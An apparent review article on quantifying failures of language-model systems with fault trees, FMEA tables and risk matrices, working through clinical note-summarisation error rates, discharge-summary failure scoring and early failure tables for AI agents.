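# Quantified fault trees and failure tables for systems built on language models, 2023 to 2026

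## Fault trees, failure tables and the numbers they need

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks one unwanted event into the combinations of causes that produce it. An engineer who assigns a probability to each cause can use the diagram to calculate the probability of the event. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) uses a table in which each row lists one way a part or step can fail, the effect of that failure, and scores for how urgently it needs attention. Both methods were developed mainly for hardware. Analysts drew the first fault trees in 1961 for a missile launch control system, and the nuclear, aerospace and car industries still use them. FMEA began in military and industrial engineering and has since spread to hospitals.

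Since 2023 a small number of research groups have applied these methods to systems that contain a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and generates new text on request. Their cases include software that summarises medical notes, pipelines that extract data from documents, agents that act through other software, and attackers who use a model to break into computers. The arithmetic in these studies is old and mostly simple, but finding the numbers it needs is harder. An engineer can test how often a valve sticks, whereas the rate at which a language model misreads a document depends on the document, the request and who judges the answer.

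### From the top event down

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst writes its direct causes underneath, then the causes of those causes, and stops at basic events, which get a probability and no further breakdown. The levels are joined by gates. Under an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur, while under an OR gate any one of them is enough. Some trees also use a voting gate, which *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) defines as needing at least *k* of its *N* inputs.

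For example, a system might answer questions from a company's documents. A retrieval step finds the relevant passage, a language model reads it and writes an answer, and a human reviewer checks the answer before it goes out. The top event in this system's fault tree is a wrong answer reaching the user.

```
Wrong answer reaches the user
└─ AND
   ├─ An error arises
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Retrieval fails (2%)
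   │     └─ Model misreads its source (3%)
   └─ Reviewer misses the error (20%)
```

Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, gives the formulas for the two gates. For an AND gate,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B once A has occurred. If A and B are independent, so that one has no bearing on the other, this shrinks to P(A) × P(B). For an OR gate,

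P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

which for independent events equals 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)).

In the example, the OR gate gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494, so an error arises in 4.94% of cases. The reviewer misses a fifth of those, so the top event has a probability of 0.0494 × 0.20 = 0.00988, or about 1.0%.

A large fault tree has many routes to the top event, and analysts list them as minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, none of which can be left out. The example has two: retrieval fails and the reviewer misses it, or the model misreads and the reviewer misses it. Jahanian works through MOCUS, a standard procedure for finding these sets. MOCUS starts with a table that holds only the top gate, then replaces each gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go side by side in one row, and each input of an OR gate gets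 its own row. When only basic events remain, the analyst deletes the redundant rows.

Adding up the probabilities of the cut sets gives a quick upper bound on the probability of the top event, here 0.4% + 0.6% = 1.0%, against an exact 0.988%. Engineers use this sum because their failure probabilities are usually so small that the overestimate hardly matters. Language models can fail often enough for it to matter. If two independent errors with probabilities of 30% and 40% are joined by an OR gate, the sum is 70%, but the exact probability is 58%.

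The list of cut sets also shows where effort would reduce risk most. Jahanian's sample tree, for a safety function with two detection paths and two shut-off valves, has seven minimal cut sets. One of them, the failure of both valves, accounts for about 95% of the total failure probability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend using cut sets to decide which routes to harm from AI to quantify first. In the question-answering example, the reviewer's miss rate is the clear first choice. The reviewer appears in both cut sets, so the probability of the top event changes in proportion to that rate.

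### When failures depend on one another

The 20% is doubtful for that reason. Suppose the company measured it by planting obvious mistakes in a batch of answers. A language model's mistakes tend to be fluent and look like correct answers, so a reviewer may miss far more of them. If the reviewer misses 60% of plausible errors, and all the errors are plausible, the probability of the top event rises to 0.0494 × 0.60 = 2.96%, even though retrieval and the model are as reliable as before. If only half the errors are plausible and the reviewer still misses 20% of the rest, it rises to about 2.0%.

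Dependence between events distorts results mainly at AND gates. In the example, the OR gate's result stays between 3% and 5%, however closely the two errors are related. The AND gate's result can range from zero, if the reviewer's lapses never coincide with an error, to 4.94%, if every error coincides with a lapse. That upper limit is five times the result under independence. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, call the need to treat events as independent the major weak point of fault tree analysis.

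A common-cause failure happens when one cause makes several separate parts fail together, as when a loss of power or hydraulic pressure disables a machine and its backup at once. The beta factor is the share of a part's failure probability that an analyst attributes to such a cause. Each valve in Jahanian's example has a 0.66% chance of being stuck when needed, so two independent valves are both stuck with a probability of about 0.0043%. If we assume a beta factor of 0.1 for illustration, that probability rises to about 0.069%, sixteen times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Two copies of one language model that check each other's work may also fail together, because they learned from the same text and may make the same mistake.

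A Bayesian network can hold dependence of this sort. It is a graph of events in which an arrow from one event to another means that the probability of the second depends on whether the first has happened. Portinale and Bobbio show how to redraw any fault tree as one:

1. Each basic event becomes a starting node with its own probability. If the same event appears in several places in the tree, it still becomes a single node.
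2. Each gate becomes a node, with arrows leading into it from its inputs.
3. Each gate node gets a table of conditional probabilities. For an AND gate the table holds a 1 where all the inputs have occurred and a 0 everywhere else; for an OR gate it holds a 1 wherever at least one has.

Redrawing the question-answering tree this way does not change its result of 0.988%. The analyst can now add a node for whether the error is plausible, draw an arrow from it to the reviewer, and enter the reviewer's miss rates, 60% for plausible errors and 20% for others. If half the errors are plausible, the result rises to 2.0%. The network can also calculate the probability of a cause from an outcome. If a wrong answer has reached the user, there is a 75% chance that it was a plausible one.

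Portinale and Bobbio used this backward reasoning on an industrial controller with three parallel channels and a majority vote. Each processor had a 17.5% chance of failing by the end of the period they modelled. If the whole system had failed, this chance rose to 38.4%. They also added an arrow from the power supplies to the processors, because a surge in a power supply can burn out a processor and no gate in their tree could express that. They gave the top event a small "leak" probability, the chance that it happens when every cause on the diagram is absent, to allow for causes that nobody listed.

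*Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) describes a further step, in which the conditional probabilities are uncertain and the result has an uncertainty band. This flexibility requires data, since a node with three yes-or-no inputs needs eight conditional probabilities where an AND gate needs none. Touzet and colleagues name scarce data and dependence between steps as two of the main obstacles to quantifying AI risks.

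### What a failure probability refers to

For hardware, the probability of a basic event usually comes from a failure rate and a test schedule. Jahanian's valves fail 1.5 times per million hours and a technician tests them once a year, which gives the 0.66%. A language model does not wear out between inspections. It fails on individual requests, so the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand, which nuclear engineers use for protection systems that sit idle until needed.

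A demand is one complete request that the system must handle, such as one document to summarise. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system, or one part of it, fails on a demand drawn at random from its operational profile. The operational profile is the mix of demands that the system meets in use, including how often each kind occurs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) base their account of reliability on this profile in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They object to using benchmark scores as reliability figures because a benchmark's mix of questions may not match real use.

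The profile matters because the misreading rate can change with it. The 3% rate could come from a model that misreads 1% of short documents and 11% of long ones, in an office where a fifth of the documents are long. In an office where half are long, the same model would misread 6%, and the top event would rise from 1.0% to 1.6% with the reviewer's failure rate still at 20%.

If demands are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p) to the power *n*. At 0.988% per demand, a run of 100 answers has a 37% chance of being free of failures; at 2.96%, the chance is about 5%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit their model to cases where each task starts in a fresh session. The independence assumption fails for an agent that carries its memory from one step to the next, since an early mistake can cause errors in every later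 step.

Measuring any of these rates requires deciding what counts as a failure. The procedure that decides is called the oracle, and it can be an answer key, a panel of doctors, a test suite or sometimes another language model. Deciding whether a valve has failed is rarely difficult, but it can be for a language model. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that do audit work, where the right answer is often a matter of professional judgement, automated evaluators score differently from run to run, and human reviewers disagree on the difficult cases. Errors in the oracle carry over into the failure rates used in the tree. If a step fails 3% of the time, and the oracle catches nine failures in ten but wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, the measured failure rate will be 4.6%.

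### The failure table

FMEA goes the other way, from parts to consequences. Analysts map the process step by step and list the ways each step can fail, called failure modes. They then note the causes and effects of each failure mode and score it. When they also rank the failures by criticality, the method is often called FMECA.

The scoring usually runs from 1 to 10 on three scales. AAPM's *FMEA Guide*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, defines occurrence as the likelihood that a particular cause of the failure exists, and severity as how bad the effect on the final outcome would be if nobody detected or corrected the failure. The third scale, detectability, runs in a direction that surprises newcomers: a high score means that the failure is hard to detect. The risk priority number is the product of the three,

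RPN = severity × occurrence × detection,

and so lies between 1 and 1,000. In a recent analysis of software that plans radiotherapy, a quality check that staff skip because they assume the system has done it got 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detectability, which makes 360.

Teams then work down the ranking. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) report on nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario who scored 63 failure modes. They followed the usual convention in their field, which flags the top quarter of risk priority numbers and anything with a severity of 8 or more. In the version of the scoring they settled on, that flagged 30 of the 63. A look-up table that the car industry introduced in 2019, which gives severity the most weight, flagged seven, all among the 30. The physicists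 found it easier to agree on severity and occurrence than on detectability, even after discussing their scores. Detectability is the score that would have to reflect the difference between a reviewer who misses 20% of errors and one who misses 60%.

Each score stands for a range, and each team chooses its own ranges. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* defines an occurrence score of 5 as once in three months and a 10 as more than once in an eight-hour shift. From 5 to 10, the score doubles but the frequency rises at least 270-fold, which is one reason many engineers object to multiplying the scores. On the paper's detectability scale, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors is on the border between 2 and 3, and one who catches 40% is on the border between 6 and 7.

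Teams mostly choose scores by discussion, but they can use counts of recorded failures instead. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* derived occurrence and detectability from one radiotherapy clinic's records. For badly drawn outlines of organs and tumours, both scores were 10, compared with published values of 6 and 5. The clinic logged even trivial errors, so the matching severity score was far lower than the published one. As a result, the products of the three scores were close, at about 200 for the clinic and 186 for the published values.

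### Language models as analysts and as parts

This section covers the analysis of systems in which a language model is a part that might fail, and the engineer wants to know how often it does. A search for "language models" and "fault tree" also turns up work in which an engineer asks a language model to write the fault tree or FMEA table for some other system, which this section does not cover.

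In the radiotherapy example above, language models help write the failure table. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had four language models propose failure modes for a planning tool. The models proposed 190, and 79 remained after the team removed duplicates and irrelevant entries. The mean risk priority number for those 79 was 110 using the models' scores and 36 using the experts' scores. These figures measure how well language models propose and score failure modes, but they don't estimate how often a language model fails at a job in a clinic.

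*Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes a similar case from the nuclear industry. Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca, who worked at the French electricity company EDF, asked Microsoft's Copilot for the fault tree of a system that needs two of its three components. Such a system fails when any two components fail, so the tree has three minimal cut sets, but Copilot produced only two. With each component failing 1% of the time, the missing pair would lower the calculated failure probability by a third, from about 0.030% to 0.020%. The authors later added that newer models had got all their examples right at the first attempt. Their main point, that engineers need automatic ways to verify such trees, does not depend on how well one chatbot performs.

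Researchers have published far more on using language models to analyse how systems fail than on analysing systems that have language models as components. Clegg, McDermid and Habli (2024), in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, found the model quick but weak at reasoning about how failures combine. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026) describes a method in which models draft failure tables from architecture diagrams and people check them. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews the field. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite six recent studies that use language models as tools for reliability and safety work, and report a notable lack of research on the reliability of the models themselves.

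## Counted errors and scored harms in clinical summaries

Doctors already use language models to summarise consultations and hospital stays, so researchers have had reason to count the errors and grade the harm they could do. Few have done both. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies from January 2019 to June 2024. Six analysed how the models failed, and one analysed the risk to patients. Ten relied on automatic scores alone. A follow-up, *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026), covered 32 studies from a literature search that ran from June 2024 to September 2025. Half analysed failures, but again only one analysed the risk to patients. That study used risk matrices, which are grids that combine how likely a harm is with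 how bad it would be.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors sentence by sentence and then rated them on a grid of this kind. Their study gives an engineer something close to a measured failure rate. In 2026 Bednarczyk's group in Geneva published a failure table for hospital discharge summaries that relies on experts' scores.

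### The system and the people who tested it

TORTUS AI, a London company founded in 2022, sells software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. TORTUS reports more than 2.5 million consultations on its platform and over 1,000 organisations using it in the NHS, Britain's public health service. The product received a UK medical device certificate in June 2026. According to the company's announcement (TORTUS, 2026), a clinician must read and approve every draft before it enters a patient's record.

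Everyone who wrote the 2025 study worked for the company at the time, including its chief executive, Dominic Pimenta. He and Asgari reviewed all the annotations and scored the errors' impact on safety. The company now lists the paper among its milestones. But the team published its prompts, and the consultations are public, so outsiders could repeat the work.

The study produced 450 notes from 18 experiments of 25 consultations each. Most of the consultations came from PriMock, a set of 57 mock GP appointments of about ten minutes each. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues had already used the set to compare software with doctors in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022). The model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The team changed the prompt or the order of steps between experiments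 and tracked the errors on an annotation platform called CREOLA (Clinical Review of LLMs and AI).

The oracle was 50 doctors, who were paid £5 per note. Two of them checked each note against the transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if it had no counterpart in the note. A senior clinician with over 20 years of experience settled disagreements.

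This oracle uses the transcript as ground truth. If speech recognition software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams" and the model copies the mistake, the doctors will find support for the sentence in the transcript and pass it. A fault tree for the whole product would need a separate basic event for transcription errors, and the study does not give a probability for it.

### Two percentages with different denominators

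The main results are a hallucination rate of 1.47% (191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes) and an omission rate of 3.45% (1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts). These rates are hard to compare because a transcript is nearly four times as long as a note. There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission rate is only a little over twice the hallucination rate.

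The omission rate also looks low because the 49,590 transcript sentences in its denominator include greetings, small talk and repeated questions, which a summary can rightly leave out. If only a third of the sentences held anything worth recording, the omission rate among those would be about 10%.

The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. Of the errors they found, 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (17%) were major. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, which is true per error. But the average note in the study contained 0.19 major hallucinations and 0.64 major omissions, so major omissions were more than three times as common.

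Examples in the 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues show how the doctors applied the rule. They graded as major hallucinations an urgent emergency department referral that the transcript did not mention and a description of chest pain as "possibly stress related", which the patient's doctor had not said. They graded leaving out that a patient had no allergies as a major omission, and leaving out a question about coughing up blood as a minor one, although the annotator commented that blood in sputum was important. Other doctors might well have graded some of these differently. The types of hallucination also overlap. One sentence about a cough made worse by smoking appears as an example of both an invented fact and an assumed cause.

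### From sentences to notes

A doctor approves a whole note, so one demand here is one note. Suppose each sentence has the same probability *p* of being a hallucination and the sentences are independent. A note of *n* sentences then contains at least one hallucination with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each sentence independently has a *p* = 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one. The notes in the study averaged 12,999 / 450 = 28.9 sentences, which lowers the chance to 35%. At the same rate per sentence, 20% of 15-sentence notes and 59% of 60-sentence notes would contain a hallucination.

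The same formula works for omissions with the transcript's average length of 110 sentences:

| Type of error | Number found | Average per note | Notes with at least one, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Major hallucination | 84 | 0.19 | 17% |
| Omission | 1,712 | 3.80 | 98% |
| Major omission | 286 | 0.64 | 47% |

The averages per note are simple division, so they hold whether or not the errors are independent. The last column assumes that they are, which is doubtful. If the model gets a complaint wrong at the start, the mistake can recur in the history, the assessment and the plan. For the same total, errors that cluster this way affect fewer notes, but each of those notes contains more of them.

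The share of notes containing a hallucination would be at most 42% (191 notes), if no two hallucinations fell in the same note, and at least 1.6% (seven notes), if they filled whole notes. If each affected note had two on average, the share would be 21%. The 35% estimate, which assumes hallucinations occur independently, is therefore close to the upper limit, and any realistic clustering would lower it.

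The published results show some clustering. In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations and 235 omissions, compared with 9 and 138 in Experiment 3, where the model wrote the note directly. In a fault tree, Experiment 5's two steps would sit under an OR gate, because a fact can go wrong in either. Experiment 5 accounts for 28% of the study's hallucinations. If we treat it separately and assume independence within each group, the estimated share of notes with a hallucination falls from 35% to about 31%.

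This unevenness also makes it hard to say what the 1.47% rate measures. The 18 experiments include tests of the prompts the product used before the study, tests of several variants the team rejected, and one experiment that started from notes already containing errors. In Experiment 17 clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and Experiment 18 used a different set of consultations. An average across these experiments describes the product's development history, but an engineer who wants a probability of failure on demand needs the count for one configuration.

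The two best configurations were Experiments 8 and 11. Experiment 8 had one major hallucination, seven minor ones and ten major omissions. Experiment 11 had two major hallucinations, one minor one and no major omissions. If Experiment 11's three hallucinations fell in three different notes, 12% of its 25 notes contained one (95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%). Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 11%.

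With so few notes, some of the reported improvements could be luck. The team rewrote the prompt between Experiments 3 and 8, and major hallucinations fell from four to one, a reported 75% reduction. If the prompts were equally good and the errors independent, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time. The fall in major omissions from 61 to none between Experiments 6 and 11 is too large to be plausibly due to luck. But the team chose the best prompts and reported their performance using the same consultations, so results on new consultations would probably be somewhat worse.

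*Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, cites a live pilot of software that listens to consultations, and the results were different. Of the 356 notes studied, 11.5% contained hallucinations, 18% contained omissions, and 5.3% contained errors with the potential for serious or imminent harm. At the length of the TORTUS notes, 11.5% would correspond to about 0.4% of sentences. Clustering or better software alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the 18% of notes with omissions and the calculated 98%. The reviewers in the pilot presumably did not count every relevant sentence that the note left out. A fault tree that takes its omission rate from a study also has to use that study's definition of an omission.

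### The risk matrix

After counting the errors, Asgari and Pimenta rated how much risk the major ones posed. They estimated the likelihood of an error from how often it occurred per 25 notes. An error in more than 90% of notes had a very high likelihood, one in 10% to 60% a medium likelihood, and one in fewer than 1% a very low likelihood, with the high and low categories in between. They then assigned the error one of five consequence levels. "Minor" covers a brief injury or an inconvenience to one patient, "major" the death or permanent disability of one patient, and "catastrophic" the death or permanent disability of several. A "major" error, by contrast, only has to be able to change the diagnosis or treatment.

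The two ratings lead to a cell in this grid, where 5 is the greatest risk:

| Consequence | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The company used an existing grid, which appears cell for cell in a clinical safety report within the NHS's *Core Information Standard*. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that makers of health software for the NHS must manage clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, so they have to carry out some kind of risk assessment. A matrix is quick to use and makes people discuss consequences as well as counts, but it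 loses a good deal of information.

The grid is symmetric, so swapping a hazard's row and column numbers, each from 1 to 5, doesn't change its rating. A problem that inconveniences one patient and occurs in nearly every note therefore gets a 3, and so does an error that could kill several patients but hardly ever occurs. Whether those risks are equal is a question of values, but the grid gives them the same rating without anyone having to justify it.

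The likelihood categories are also wide. An error that could kill one patient gets a 2 whether it occurs in 0.9% of notes or in one note in a million. Over 2.5 million consultations, the first rate would produce 22,500 errors and the second two or three. Experiments with 25 notes are too small to show whether an error belongs in the lowest likelihood category, because a single occurrence is already a rate of 4% and an error looks very unlikely only if it never occurs in the sample.

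The rating also depends on how finely the analyst divides the errors. An error with a "considerable" consequence that affects 12% of notes has a medium likelihood and gets a 3. If the analyst splits it into two types that affect 6% each, each has a low likelihood and gets a 2, although the risk to patients is the same. Fault trees avoid this problem because an OR gate adds the parts together.

In this study, likelihood means the chance that an error appears in the draft. For a patient to be harmed, the clinician who approves the note must also miss the error, and somebody must act on it. The matrix assumes that both happen. This is a reasonable precaution when comparing prompts, but the ratings do not measure how often patients are harmed.

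### Are the notes better than a doctor's?

Asgari and colleagues state in their abstract that they reduced major errors "below previously reported human note-taking rates". The human figures come from Moramarco and colleagues, who found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in notes by doctors. Asgari and colleagues round these to one error and four omissions, and compare them with the 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions they found in the 25 notes of Experiment 8.

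The human figures, however, count errors of every kind, and the figures for Experiment 8 count only the major ones. The published counts allow a fairer comparison:

| Notes | Hallucinations or incorrect statements per note | Omissions per note |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, Experiment 8, major errors only | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Asgari and colleagues, Experiment 8, all errors | 0.32 | 3.4 |
| Asgari and colleagues, Experiment 11, all errors | 0.12 | 2.2 |
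| Moramarco and colleagues, doctors' notes | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Moramarco and colleagues, older models' notes | 3.9 | 6.6 |

In this comparison, the model's notes still contain far fewer false statements than the doctors' notes. They also have fewer omissions, by a small margin in Experiment 8 and a moderate one in Experiment 11.

The two teams also used different standards for what counted as an error. Moramarco and colleagues had five GPs listen to each recording, take their own notes, and correct five notes on the same consultation without knowing that a doctor had written one of them. Every false statement they corrected counted as an error. The GPs often disagreed, scoring 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The paper cites 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value. A senior clinician rechecked two of the doctors' notes and confirmed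 the errors in one. He found nothing wrong in the other, where the GPs had marked conditions that the doctor had reasonably inferred from what the patient described. Some of the 1.3 errors per note may therefore be sound clinical judgement. The doctors' notes were also shorter, at 17 sentences on average, and some GPs count as omissions details that others leave out as a matter of style.

Asgari and colleagues made one comparison in which the annotators checked clinicians' notes in the same way as the model's. In this comparison, Experiment 17, members of the company's clinical team wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. This is better evidence than the comparison in the abstract, and its result is more mixed.

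For hospital discharge summaries, the evidence tends to favour physicians over language models. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared the two for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers rated the overall quality as similar, but the model's summaries were more likely to contain errors. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. Only one summary, by the model, scored 4 or higher. A fault tree needs the share of summaries that score this high, which the averages don't give and one case in 100 is too few to estimate.

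### A failure table for discharge summaries

In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), eight experts from several disciplines used published studies and their own discussions to identify 14 ways a generated discharge summary can fail. They also adapted the three scales of a traditional FMECA, so that each failure gets a score from 1 to 5 for occurrence, severity and detectability.

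To test the table, the team had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, write 36 discharge summaries from real records at the Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers annotated the summaries independently in two rounds. Their agreement improved between rounds, and by the second it was moderate to substantial on which failures were present and good on how severe and how detectable they were. The reviewers gave the method an average of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire.

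The agreement shows that trained reviewers can apply the table in much the same way, which is an advance on the GPs who could not agree about omissions in the mock consultations. The usability score shows that the reviewers found the table convenient. But nobody followed patients, so we don't know whether a failure with a severity score of 4 does them more harm than one with a 3. The reviewers were also looking for errors, and a doctor who signs a summary at the end of a shift may find the same errors much harder to detect.

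The occurrence scores have the weakest basis, because the 36 summaries describe only four patients, or nine per patient if the team divided them evenly. Summaries of one patient draw on the same records, so they are likely to go wrong in the same places. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of summaries per patient and *ρ* measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the results for one patient are. If we take ρ = 0.5 for illustration, the divisor is 5 and the 36 summaries carry as much information as about seven independent ones.

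If a failure never appears in 36 independent summaries, we can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 8% of all such summaries. If the 36 summaries come from four patients, and each patient's summaries always succeed or fail together, the sample is effectively four and the limit rises to 53%. Four patients also cannot represent a hospital's operational profile, which includes people with very different conditions and lengths of stay.

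### What happens when the scores are multiplied

The abstract of the Geneva study does not give a rule for combining the three scores. The customary rule is to multiply them into a risk priority number, which on 5-point scales runs from 1 to 125. Two imaginary failures show what this does:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary leaves out a life-threatening drug allergy | 5 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
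| The summary gives the wrong ward name | 2 | 5 | 2 | 20 |

The allergy error, which is rare, hard to spot and potentially fatal, gets the same score of 20 as the wrong ward name, which is common, easy to spot and mostly a nuisance. Seven other combinations of scores also multiply to 20. Ties are common because the three scales can be filled in 125 ways but give only 30 different products.

Two errors with tied scores can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose, using invented frequencies, that the allergy error occurs in one summary in 1,000 and the reviewer misses it 80% of the time, while the ward error occurs in one in five and the reviewer misses it 20% of the time. The allergy error then gets past the reviewer in 0.08% of summaries and the ward error in 4%, which is 50 times as often. If a missed allergy is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong ward name, the allergy error does 20 times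 as much total harm. If it is only ten times as harmful, the ward error does five times as much. The ranking depends on that harm ratio, which can't be derived from severity scores of 5 and 2.

The underlying problem is that the scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without showing how far apart they are. An AND gate multiplies the probability of an error by the probability that the reviewer misses it to give another probability, but the product of their ranks is not a probability. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on safety checks in radiotherapy, acknowledges that its scores are ordinal judgements by experts and calls its framework "semi-quantitative".

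The scales in that report come from a standard guide to failure tables in radiotherapy. Raising the occurrence score from 1 to 2 doubles the frequency of a failure, from 0.01% to 0.02%. Raising the detectability score from 1 to 2 increases the chance that nobody notices the failure twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%. Lowering either score from 2 to 1 therefore halves the risk priority number, but better prevention would halve the number of undetected failures, while better checking would cut it by 95%.

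Adding the scores would sometimes make more sense than multiplying them. If each step on all three scales multiplies the real quantity by the same fixed factor, adding scores corresponds to multiplying quantities. The allergy error would score 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 and the ward error 2 + 5 + 2 = 9, which breaks the tie the way most doctors would. But real scales are seldom that regular, as the radiotherapy figures show.

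Risk matrices that multiply scores have the same weakness. A health service matrix from the HSC Business Services Organisation (2026) in Northern Ireland multiplies a consequence score by a likelihood score, each from 1 to 5. A catastrophic event rated "rare" scores 5 and a minor event rated "possible" scores 6, so the minor event ranks higher, although both are graded "moderate". On the grid that Asgari and colleagues used, events in the same positions score 3 and 2, so the catastrophic event ranks higher, and an analyst could reverse the order of the two hazards by choosing the other grid.

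Teams use the product to decide which failures to discuss first, so a wrong order is a problem even if nobody claims that a failure with a score of 40 is exactly twice as bad as one with a score of 20. The usual defence, that the product only sets priorities, is a fair reply to complaints about false precision and works well enough when the scores are far apart. To deal with wrong orderings, many teams flag every failure with a high severity score, whatever its product, as the radiotherapy physicists in Ontario did. That rule would put the allergy error ahead of the ward name, which has the same product. With only 14 failure modes, a team could also discuss all of them without calculating any products.

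### Scores that the authors assigned themselves

The defence is harder to accept when the scores come from neither a panel nor a sample of outputs. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) score eight kinds of harm from language models in medicine from 0 to 10, separately for patients and clinicians. They give equal weight to how common and how severe each harm is. For patients, privacy scores 9, misinformation 8, and diagnostic error 7. Unclear legal liability scores 4 for patients and 8 for clinicians. They stress that the scores are ordinal and meant only to help readers decide where to direct their efforts, although the table is titled "Quantitative risk matrix".

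The scores draw on very different kinds of evidence. For privacy, the table cites 133 million US health records breached in 2023. That count covers the whole health system, so it doesn't measure how much language models add to the danger. For the loss of clinical skills, the table has no score for patients, but the text gives them a score of 2.

The misinformation score depends on which studies it is based on. The table cites hallucination rates of 1% to 2% in tightly constrained note-taking and more than 60% on open-ended clinical cases. Where studies disagreed like this, Moëll and Sand Aronsson used the higher-risk setting because they judged it closer to how people use chatbots. Part of the gap may come from different denominators. If the lower figure is a share of sentences, as the TORTUS study's 1.47% is, a third of all notes could contain a hallucination.

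The choice affects the ranking as well as the score. If misinformation's score of 8 is a simple average of its two ratings, lowering the rating for how common hallucinations are by six points, to reflect the note-taking studies, would reduce the score to 5. Misinformation would then drop from second to sixth among the seven harms that have a score for patients. A hospital that only wants software to draft notes should arguably use the lower score, which would change its priorities.

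## Failure tables for agents

An agent is a language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out through other software, such as a web browser, a database or an email account. An agent may act on its own mistake before anyone sees it, whereas a faulty discharge summary still needs a doctor's signature. Since 2025 several groups have drawn up failure tables for agents. These tables cover a wider range of failures than the clinical ones, but most have no occurrence scores and some have no scores at all.

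### What the tables contain

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list causes, warning signs and controls for 12 failure modes, including unsafe actions and corrupted memory. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, list typical failures for 11 layers of an AI system, from overheating processors up to agents with conflicting goals. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, grade the severity of 12 failure modes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) includes a risk score for each of the 17 agents in a simulated inventory. Touzet and colleagues work through one example row in words.

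| Source | What the table covers | Rows | Scores | Basis for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | AI systems, including agents | 12 failure modes | None | None |
| Lin and Zhang | AI systems, from hardware to agents | 11 layers | None | None |
| Syed and colleagues | Agents in general | 12 failure modes | Severity: critical or high | The authors' judgement |
| *Recursive Governance* | Simulated agents doing financial work | One per agent | One risk score | Ratings chosen for a simulation |
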